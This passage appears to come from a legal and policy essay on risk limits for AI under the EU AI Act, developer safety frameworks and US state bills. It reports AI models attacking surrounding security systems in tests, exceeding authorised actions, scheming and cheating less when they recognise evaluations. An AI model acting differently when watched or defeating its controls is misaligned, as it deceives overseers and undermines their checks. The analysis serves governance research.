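Teichmann's later article, *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the adopted text through the British standard of what is reasonably practicable. He matches the Act to HSE's three regions, with banned practices at the top, high-risk systems in the middle and most ordinary AI in the broadly acceptable region. On his reading, a provider must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and this duty becomes stricter as technology improves. For example, a provider may tolerate some bias in a system only until someone finds a way to remove it.

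This would make Article 9 easier to apply, but it does not fit the wording well. "Technically feasible" does not refer to cost. Article 9 includes only technological feasibility, one of the two kinds in American workplace law, and Advocate General Mengozzi contrasted "technically feasible" with the British test.

Teichmann relies partly on paragraph 4, which mentions "an appropriate balance in implementing the measures". That phrase seems to be about conflicts between the Act's requirements, for example when reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The general principle that EU law should not impose disproportionate burdens supports him better, because a court could use it to excuse an extravagantly expensive measure.

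He also gives two answers on whether a serious risk is acceptable when nobody knows how to reduce it. He writes that a provider should not deploy a system if even state-of-the-art measures leave an unacceptable risk. But he suggests that the provider of a system that balances an electricity grid might defend a rare, unsolved failure as already as low as reasonably practicable, "and thus acceptable until new solutions emerge". If that defence worked, any risk would become acceptable once the provider ran out of ways to reduce it, and the acceptability test would add nothing to the reduction duty. His stricter answer fits paragraph 5 better, because that paragraph makes acceptability a separate requirement.

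### Why general-purpose models have separate rules

Article 9 requires providers to assess a system's risks in light of its "intended purpose", meaning the use they specify in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The maker of a tool for sorting job applications can list the ways the tool might wrong an applicant, but the developer of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, cannot do this for every possible use. If a recruitment company builds its sorting tool on such a model, that company is the provider of the high-risk system and owes the duties in Article 9. The model's developer normally owes them only if it markets a system of its own for a high-risk use.

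Article 55, which the negotiators added after the Commission's proposal, covers the dangers of the model itself. It applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering. Misalignment is relevant because a recital mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention.

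Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risks but doesn't specify whether they must do what is reasonable, what is technically feasible or something else. By itself, it also doesn't require the residual risk to be acceptable.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, goes further for companies that sign it. A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risks again. Every signatory must also consider the risk of losing control of a model, including through misalignment.

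Each company that signs the Code sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in its safety framework. It normally has to define measurable levels of capability for each risk, justify them, and allow a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards. The Code sets no maximum risk. A company must hold a model back if it cannot find the risk acceptable. In form, this puts the burden of proof on the company, but the company also decides how much evidence is enough, subject to questions from the Commission. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must show compliance with Article 55 in some other way.

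### A standard that leaves the level open

CEN and another European standards body, CENELEC, are preparing a standard, prEN 18228, to help providers comply with Article 9. If it becomes a harmonised standard, providers that follow it will gain a presumption of conformity, as device makers do. Under the draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the provider reduces the risks and judges whether what remains is acceptable. The draft requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk ...".

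It defines acceptable risk as the level accepted "in a given context based on the current values of society". A provider therefore has to interpret society's values as well as estimate its system's risks. A note describes consultation as "useful" for interpreting those values, which is much weaker than the public involvement Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted.

Two of the draft's other definitions would cause difficulty when a hazard is poorly understood. The draft defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but the probability may be unknown. It defines the state of the art as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice", which need not include research "still in an experimental stage". Methods for examining a model's aims directly, instead of inferring them from its behaviour, are still largely experimental, so a provider could probably follow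 the standard without using them.

The draft also covers fundamental rights, and it counts interference with a right as harm even if the person never notices, as when somebody secretly reads their private data. It distinguishes rights that the law may restrict under certain conditions from "absolute" rights, which nobody may ever infringe. A provider would struggle to defend any rate of infringing an absolute right as acceptable, so human rights law may set a limit that Article 9 does not.

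The work is more than a year behind schedule. *AI Risk Management*, an entry in the iTeh Standards online catalogue, gives February 2025 as the due date for submitting the draft to an enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, but the draft reached that stage only on 7 May 2026. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is open for comment until 11 November, and iTeh Standards forecasts that the final European standard will be published on 30 March 2027.

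To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the usual final vote after a successful enquiry. They would address comments from the enquiry in the next version, so the first version could take effect with known faults. But the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that a companion standard on quality management failed its enquiry, which closed in January 2026 and produced 1,288 comments. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité now lists that standard as published.

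Because these committees influence how much risk the public will bear, their procedures have attracted scrutiny. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has been examining whether the Commission adopts AI standards openly and accountably. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the Commission's detailed reply in February 2026 had clarified several aspects of its role.

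### Dates and enforcement

Most duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). According to its recitals, compliance was harder than expected partly because standards were delayed. The postponed duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

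Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

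The Commission's power to withdraw a model does not depend on any fixed level of risk, and in this respect it resembles a British prohibition notice. As of early October 2026, the Commission had held this power for only two months and did not appear to have used it to stop a model.

### Whether the Act sets a limit

Article 9 both requires providers to reduce risk and limits the risk that may remain. A provider that has taken every technically feasible measure must still keep its system off the market if the remaining risk is unacceptable. But the Act sets no numerical limit like HSE's 1 in 1,000 or EPA's 1 in 10,000. If the draft standard takes effect unchanged, a provider could gain the presumption of conformity while applying a limit that it set itself. How much the limit restrains providers would then depend on whether national authorities were willing to challenge the providers' judgement.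 For general-purpose models, the Act itself imposes only a duty to reduce risk, and the limit comes from the voluntary Code.

The Omnibus adds a stricter condition for one kind of harm. From 2 December 2026, the Act will ban AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It will also ban other systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood that the system produces such material.

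A provider that installed every known safeguard but could not demonstrate a sufficient result would therefore have to keep its system off the market. The meaning of "sufficiently" is debatable, but testers can at least request the forbidden images and see whether the system produces them. No comparable request would reliably expose a misaligned system.

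## Conditions for stopping in developers' policies and US state bills

In May 2024, more than a year before the EU published its Code of Practice, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to hold back any model that was too dangerous. They did so by agreeing to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would continue developing a model, or release it, only if it assessed that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. If no safeguards could keep the risk below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

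This commitment has the form of a risk limit, because a company that has tried everything and still cannot keep the risk below the threshold must stop. It also resembles a proof condition, since a company that cannot assess the residual risk has no basis for proceeding. But the companies choose the thresholds and make the assessments, with input from governments "as appropriate". The commitments are voluntary, and a company may change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

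At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds could have stopped the companies from choosing the level themselves. The following February, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) still found no common definition or scale for deciding which risks were intolerable.

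### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The Seoul commitments let companies define a threshold by what a model can do or by how much risk it poses. A capability threshold might be the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A risk threshold concerns how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do.

As an invented example, suppose a model can give this help and ten groups a year try to get it. Each group has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards and, after that, a 10% chance of carrying out an attack. The expected number of attacks is 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or one in a century. If better safeguards cut the 1% to 0.1%, the expected rate falls to one attack in a thousand years. The model exceeds the capability threshold in both cases, because its abilities have not changed. It would exceed a risk threshold of one attack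 in 500 years only with the weaker safeguards.

The risk threshold is closer to what people care about, which is why Koessler and colleagues argued for defining thresholds mainly in terms of risk. But all three inputs in the example are guesses. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. They call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but one that testers can measure without predicting how many people will misuse a model. Whoever sets a capability threshold still makes a judgement about acceptable risk, usually without stating it.

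Raman and colleagues recommend combining several measures and setting "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. For a model that a developer plans to let anyone download, for example, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert, because the developer cannot withdraw the model later. They also suggest setting some thresholds without taking a model's safeguards into account, since users can often bypass them.

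Raman and colleagues also suggest running a larger trial to narrow the range of plausible results when that range includes the threshold. Suppose a trial finds that a model raises novices' success at a dangerous task by 5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1 to 12, and the threshold is 10. The model passes if the developer compares the average with the threshold, but fails if the developer uses the top of the range.

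In most company frameworks, crossing a capability threshold triggers a requirement for stronger safeguards, much as a yearly dose of 15 millisieverts triggers an investigation under the British radiation rules. Whether the company has to stop depends on what its framework requires when it cannot provide those safeguards.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company has taken measures that will "keep risks below acceptable levels".

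The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold, and to apply a higher level of safeguards, unless it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. If the company could not provide these safeguards or an adequate temporary substitute, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. It would also pause the training of equally or more capable models until its security against theft met the required standard. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harsher measures.

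One threshold concerned alignment directly. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have to make an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case could rest on monitoring and other safeguards as well as on evidence of alignment, so the threshold did not strictly require Anthropic to verify alignment. It was still one of the closest things to a requirement to prove alignment that any developer had adopted.

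Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the safeguards the company thinks the whole industry should adopt, but says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The affirmative case became a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, with a higher threshold: a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

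Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models at that higher threshold:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

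Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is probably where the temptation to cut corners would be greatest. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, which leaves the company free to decide against pausing.

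The new policy relies instead on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each report, the company must explain whether it believes that the risks of its models "are justified by corresponding benefits". A benefit-risk test has therefore replaced the risk limit. European medical device law also uses a benefit-risk test, but it counts only benefits to patients and users. When Anthropic justifies a decision partly by comparison with its competitors, the benefits it considers include its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy, so remaining a leading developer becomes a reason to accept more risk.

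### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic dropped the pledge in anticipation of this conflict between safety and competition, which it acknowledged had not yet arisen.

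In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) also described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, developers have released more powerful models. Anthropic had added safeguards as a precaution, but found that uncertain evidence did little to persuade governments or other companies to act.

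Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need might also be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic treated this as a reason to change its limit, although under a strict limit a developer that could not provide a safeguard would have reason to stop.

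Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old pledge was weaker than many people thought. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The first version limited this exception to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe, and the second version broadened it.

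They also report the argument that a company required to pause when it crosses a threshold has a reason not to admit crossing it. Koessler and colleagues had made a similar point about estimates of risk. Without a required pause, Anthropic may describe the danger more candidly.

Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pledge to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas reporting a high risk and justifying the release anyway will cause less alarm. On balance, they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, however, many outsiders believed that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that such promises from any AI company were worthless.

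The argument from competition is serious because one company's pause might leave the total risk unchanged or even increase it. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops. Raman and colleagues warn that judging each new model against those already available is a "slippery slope", since each release raises the baseline for the next. British safety law avoids this problem because HSE's limit for workers applies to every employer, so a factory owner cannot justify exceeding it by pointing to a rival's more dangerous factory.

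Under the policy, changes are proposed by Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. No law required Anthropic to make the pledge or prevented the company from withdrawing it.

### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

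A model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. For a model at this level, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards would have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development and after release.

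The framework did not specify what would count as sufficient. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI had promised to stop until it wrote a standard, and could decide how demanding that standard would be.

The promise became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's agents had also recently been involved in a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI cites both developments in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) as reasons to strengthen its safeguards during training.

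On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI also said that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

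Before releasing Astra, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. When it released the model, it at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. These delays and restrictions were a real disadvantage for a company competing with other developers, and a developer with no framework might not have accepted them.

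It is less clear whether OpenAI did what its framework required. During August it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, so it did not halt completely. OpenAI could reply that the framework required a halt only once a model had reached the Critical level, and that in August it only suspected this. But it confirmed the level in the same announcement that declared the safeguards sufficient. If only a confirmed finding triggers the halt, a company can avoid halting by finishing its safeguards before it confirms the finding. Anthropic's 2025 policy had closed this gap by treating a threshold as crossed when the company could not show otherwise.

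The wording compared here comes from OpenAI's April 2025 framework. OpenAI may have revised it before Astra's release, but in September 2026 the company still used the same definition of the Critical cyber level and the same test of sufficiency.

The evidence for the safeguards came mainly from tests of behaviour. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also had other layers of protection, including software that monitors users' requests. In another test, OpenAI gave both models very hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

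That result is encouraging, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But by Santos-Grueiro's argument, a misaligned system that could recognise such tests would also have a perfect record. OpenAI partly allowed for this by adding monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. It also cautioned that the figures described behaviour under test conditions, not in normal use.

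Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. No American law set a level of risk at which OpenAI had to withhold Astra. In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice are expected to find a model's risks acceptable, but by their own criteria.

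Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Its predecessor had performed well on this point, so good results for one model are weak evidence about the next.

The framework's thresholds, which all concern what a model can do, did not clearly require this decision. Misalignment matters under them only because it affects which safeguards are needed and whether those safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI made the decision itself, based on its own tests, and no law required it. The case shows that a developer will sometimes stop voluntarily when a test reveals a problem. It is much weaker evidence of what a developer would do with a model that passes every test but whose alignment nobody can verify.

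### Two bills that would have banned release

A law could remove the difficulty that Anthropic described, at least among the companies it covers, because none of them could gain a competitive advantage by ignoring the condition. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic should, by its own logic, be campaigning harder for such a law. Legislators in two states passed bills that included such a condition, but it did not become binding in either state.

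California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It concerned "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also included comparable harm done by a model acting with limited human oversight, so it could cover some consequences of misalignment.

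The bill required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Separately, it prohibited them from releasing a model that posed such a risk, or using it for much beyond training and testing.

To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, how the plan compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models, how faithfully the developer had followed the plan, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose such a risk, but legislators changed this to "reasonable care" in August 2024. Reasonable assurance would have been closer to a proof condition, because it depends on what a developer can establish about the model, whereas reasonable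 care depends on how the developer behaves.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused in specified ways.

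Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, completed in 2026, removed the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk and replaced most of the bill's text with provisions modelled on a newer Californian law. The amended act requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

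### What California requires instead

Newsom signed California's newer law, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025, a year after his veto. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious safety incidents.

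The law requires companies to describe how they set capability thresholds and choose safeguards, but leaves both choices to the companies. It does not set a maximum risk or require a company to stop if its safeguards prove inadequate.

The law could, however, give a voluntary promise legal force, because a company must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promises in its framework to halt at a certain threshold, continuing past it would break the law. The effect is limited, because the company can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification for the change. A $1 million penalty is also small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

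Companies can also keep their most demanding promises out of the document they write to meet their statutory duties. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic addresses those duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also a separate document, refers to frontier safety laws. Breaking a pledge in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would therefore not automatically violate SB 53, though the separation may simply be meant to keep legal paperwork apart from broader policy.

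Supporters of this approach can argue that legislators do not yet know enough to choose a limit. Published frameworks and incident reports would help them choose one later, and a bad limit could stop useful work without preventing a disaster. Anthropic's difficulty in telling whether its models had crossed its own thresholds gives this argument some support. But until legislators set a limit, the law cannot stop a company that openly reports a serious risk from releasing the model anyway.

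### Whether a ban on unreasonable risk is a limit

The bans in the two bills can be read as risk limits or as tests of reasonable conduct. The difference matters most for a developer that has taken every available precaution and still has a dangerous model.

The structure of SB 1047 supports reading its ban as a limit. The duty of reasonable care concerned the developer's conduct, while the ban concerned the risk from the model. Suppose two companies have models that pose the same unreasonable risk, though one took every known precaution and the other was careless. Only the careless company has broken the duty of care, but under the ban neither may release its model. If a careful developer could always release its model, the ban would have added nothing to the duty of care, and courts usually try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant.

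The other reading rests on the word "unreasonable", which gives courts a reason to balance risk, cost and usefulness as they do in negligence cases. Neither bill set a maximum probability. A developer could therefore argue that a risk nobody knows how to reduce is reasonable if the model is valuable enough. It might add that its precautions matched those of every other leading company. If courts accepted these arguments, the ban would stop only developers who had left out a sensible precaution and so had already broken the duty of care.

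Legislators might also have included both duties because they apply at different times. A court can judge a safety plan before anyone releases a model, whereas the ban applies at release. The ban would therefore not be redundant even if it uses the same standard of reasonableness, because the developer would have to apply that standard again to the finished model.

The ban is probably best understood as a limit on risk that rises with a model's benefits, like the benefit-risk test for medical devices. Suppose one model speeds up the search for cancer drugs and another makes cartoons, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a critical harm. A court might find the risk reasonable for the first and unreasonable for the second. A fixed limit of 1 in 100,000 would stop both. If both developers had taken every reasonable precaution, a pure duty of care would allow both models, but the ban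 could still stop the cartoon model.

It is uncertain how often the ban would have stopped anything, partly because of the burden of proof. The developer would have judged the risk before release. If the attorney general then sued, the state would normally have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, relying heavily on the developer's own test results. Courts will not settle how to read such a ban unless a legislature enacts one and keeps it.

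## What each structure would require of a developer that cannot verify alignment

No court has applied any of these structures to a developer that cannot verify alignment, so this comparison uses a hypothetical case. Suppose a company has trained a new AI system and wants to release it. The company has applied every safety measure known to the field, and the system passes its tests. Informed people's estimates of the chance that the system is misaligned and causes a catastrophe still range from 0.1% to 10%, and nobody can show who is right. To keep the arithmetic simple, a catastrophe here means the death of everyone alive, about 8 billion people, although many of the feared disasters would kill fewer.

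The range is an assumption, since there is no agreed way to calculate such a figure. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2023 put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10–25%. His estimate was for AI as a whole, so it doesn't apply to one company's next model. Developers are much more reassuring about particular models. OpenAI, for example, said in September 2026 that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm from Astra.

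### What tests could show by late 2026

Developers' confidence rests partly on tests, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found this ability grows with each generation of models. A simulated workplace that seemed real to one model may therefore look artificial to the next. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. The article adds that the models may also understand how Anthropic monitors them, which would weaken the case for relying on monitoring instead.

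Anthropic has tried to measure the problem by reading its models' internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, these readings suggested that the model took the situation for a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

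A small experiment on another Anthropic model suggests that models can cheat much less when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task with a tempting way to cheat, but in only 7% when one added line told it that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but at these rates a test that was this obvious to the model would have missed about four-fifths of the cheating.

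Other evidence points the opposite way. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real work with OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real ones only roughly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites a finding that models that say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would.

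Tests may overstate misalignment as well as hide it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, allows for both errors. A model may misbehave because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nothing is at stake, or behave well because it recognises an alignment test. Developers therefore cannot be sure that a good result is accurate, though they have some reason to discount a bad one.

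More realistic tests will help, but perhaps only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models. A model that receives such a task therefore has good reason to suspect a test, however convincing the details. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Whether a company may release a model after such a refusal depends on whether the law imposes a duty to reduce risk or a limit on acceptable risk.

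### The two duties to reduce risk

Under the British duty, the company may release its system whether the true chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%. It must prove that no further measure was reasonably practicable, and it can, because it has taken every known measure. If researchers later find a better technique, the company must adopt it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

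*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives an example of the risk that remains under such a duty. OpenAI and the research group Apollo used a special form of training to reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Scheming fell from over 10% to under 1%. The developer may then accept the remainder as residual risk. In ordinary safety engineering, too, the "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. But an AI company that accepts a residual risk of catastrophe does so mostly on behalf of other people.

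Feakins and colleagues would also closely examine the claim that the company had done everything. They complain that safety arguments for AI concentrate on tests shortly before release. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and a test flight without a crash would not be enough to show that. A British inspector could likewise ask what data the company used and whether it chose a design whose reasoning people can follow. These questions might reveal several measures that a real developer had missed, but the imaginary company has taken them all.

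The American feasibility duty gives the same result for different reasons. A regulator like OSHA would first have to show that the risk was significant. A 0.1% chance that everyone dies gives each person a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, which is OSHA's usual benchmark for significant risk over a working life, so even the lowest estimate might qualify. But the regulator could then require only what the industry can carry out and survive financially, and the company has already done that.

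### Weighing the benefits

Under a benefit-risk test, the system must do enough good to justify the danger. Suppose it would speed up medical research and save 50 million lives over 20 years, but might cause a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the expected loss is 8 million lives and the system passes. At 10%, the expected loss is 800 million and it fails badly. The break-even point is about 0.6%, well inside the range of estimates for the chance of catastrophe.

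A developer that decides for itself whether its system's risk is acceptable can choose a risk estimate near the bottom of the range and release the system. European medical device law requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that the benefits outweigh the risks, which a developer that cannot verify alignment could not do.

Lost benefits are a serious objection to stopping any useful technology. In this example, 2.5 million people whom the system would have saved die in every year of delay. But the company could still release the system later, and a year's delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.03 percentage points. Almost any progress in that year would be enough if the chance is 10%, but if it is 0.1%, researchers would have to remove nearly a third of the risk. The case for waiting depends on whether they are likely to learn anything useful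 in the meantime.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits decisions this uncertain. They mention robust decision making, an alternative from climate planning in which planners test each option against many plausible futures. In the example, immediate release gains 42 million lives if the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and loses 750 million if it is 10%. A year's delay loses 2.5 million in either case, and the company then faces the choice again. A planner who wanted to avoid very bad outcomes would wait. Ziosi and colleagues caution that such methods remain largely untested for advanced AI.

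### The limit and the burden of proof

Several proposals would have governments set a limit on risk and require developers to show that their risk is below it. Wasil and colleagues suggest, purely as an illustration, a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the risk that AI systems escape human control on a large scale. The estimates for the imaginary system are between 100 and 10,000 times higher.

They don't say what period the figure covers. Koessler and colleagues point out that anyone setting a limit must specify this. If the 0.1% chance falls within one year, each person's risk of death is ten times HSE's limit for the public. If it is spread evenly over ten years, the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, exactly at that limit. That is also below the 1-in-5,000 annual frequency at which HSE considers an accident that kills 50 people or more intolerable, though HSE did not choose that figure with human extinction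 in mind.

Some regulators set a lower limit on an accident's probability the more people it would kill. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear criterion that limits the probability of an accident killing 10 people to 1 in 100,000 a year, and of one killing 100 people to 1 in 10 million. Extending the formula to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of about 1.6 in 10²³ a year, and no conceivable evidence could show that a new technology met it. Even for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits they found across industries and countries range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

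Suppose a legislature sets the limit at 1%. If the regulator has to prove that the system exceeds the limit, it will probably fail, because several credible estimates are lower. The company will also fail if it has to prove that the system is below the limit, because several estimates are higher. Both results would be the same for any limit from 0.2% to 8%, but reversing the burden of proof would change which side loses.

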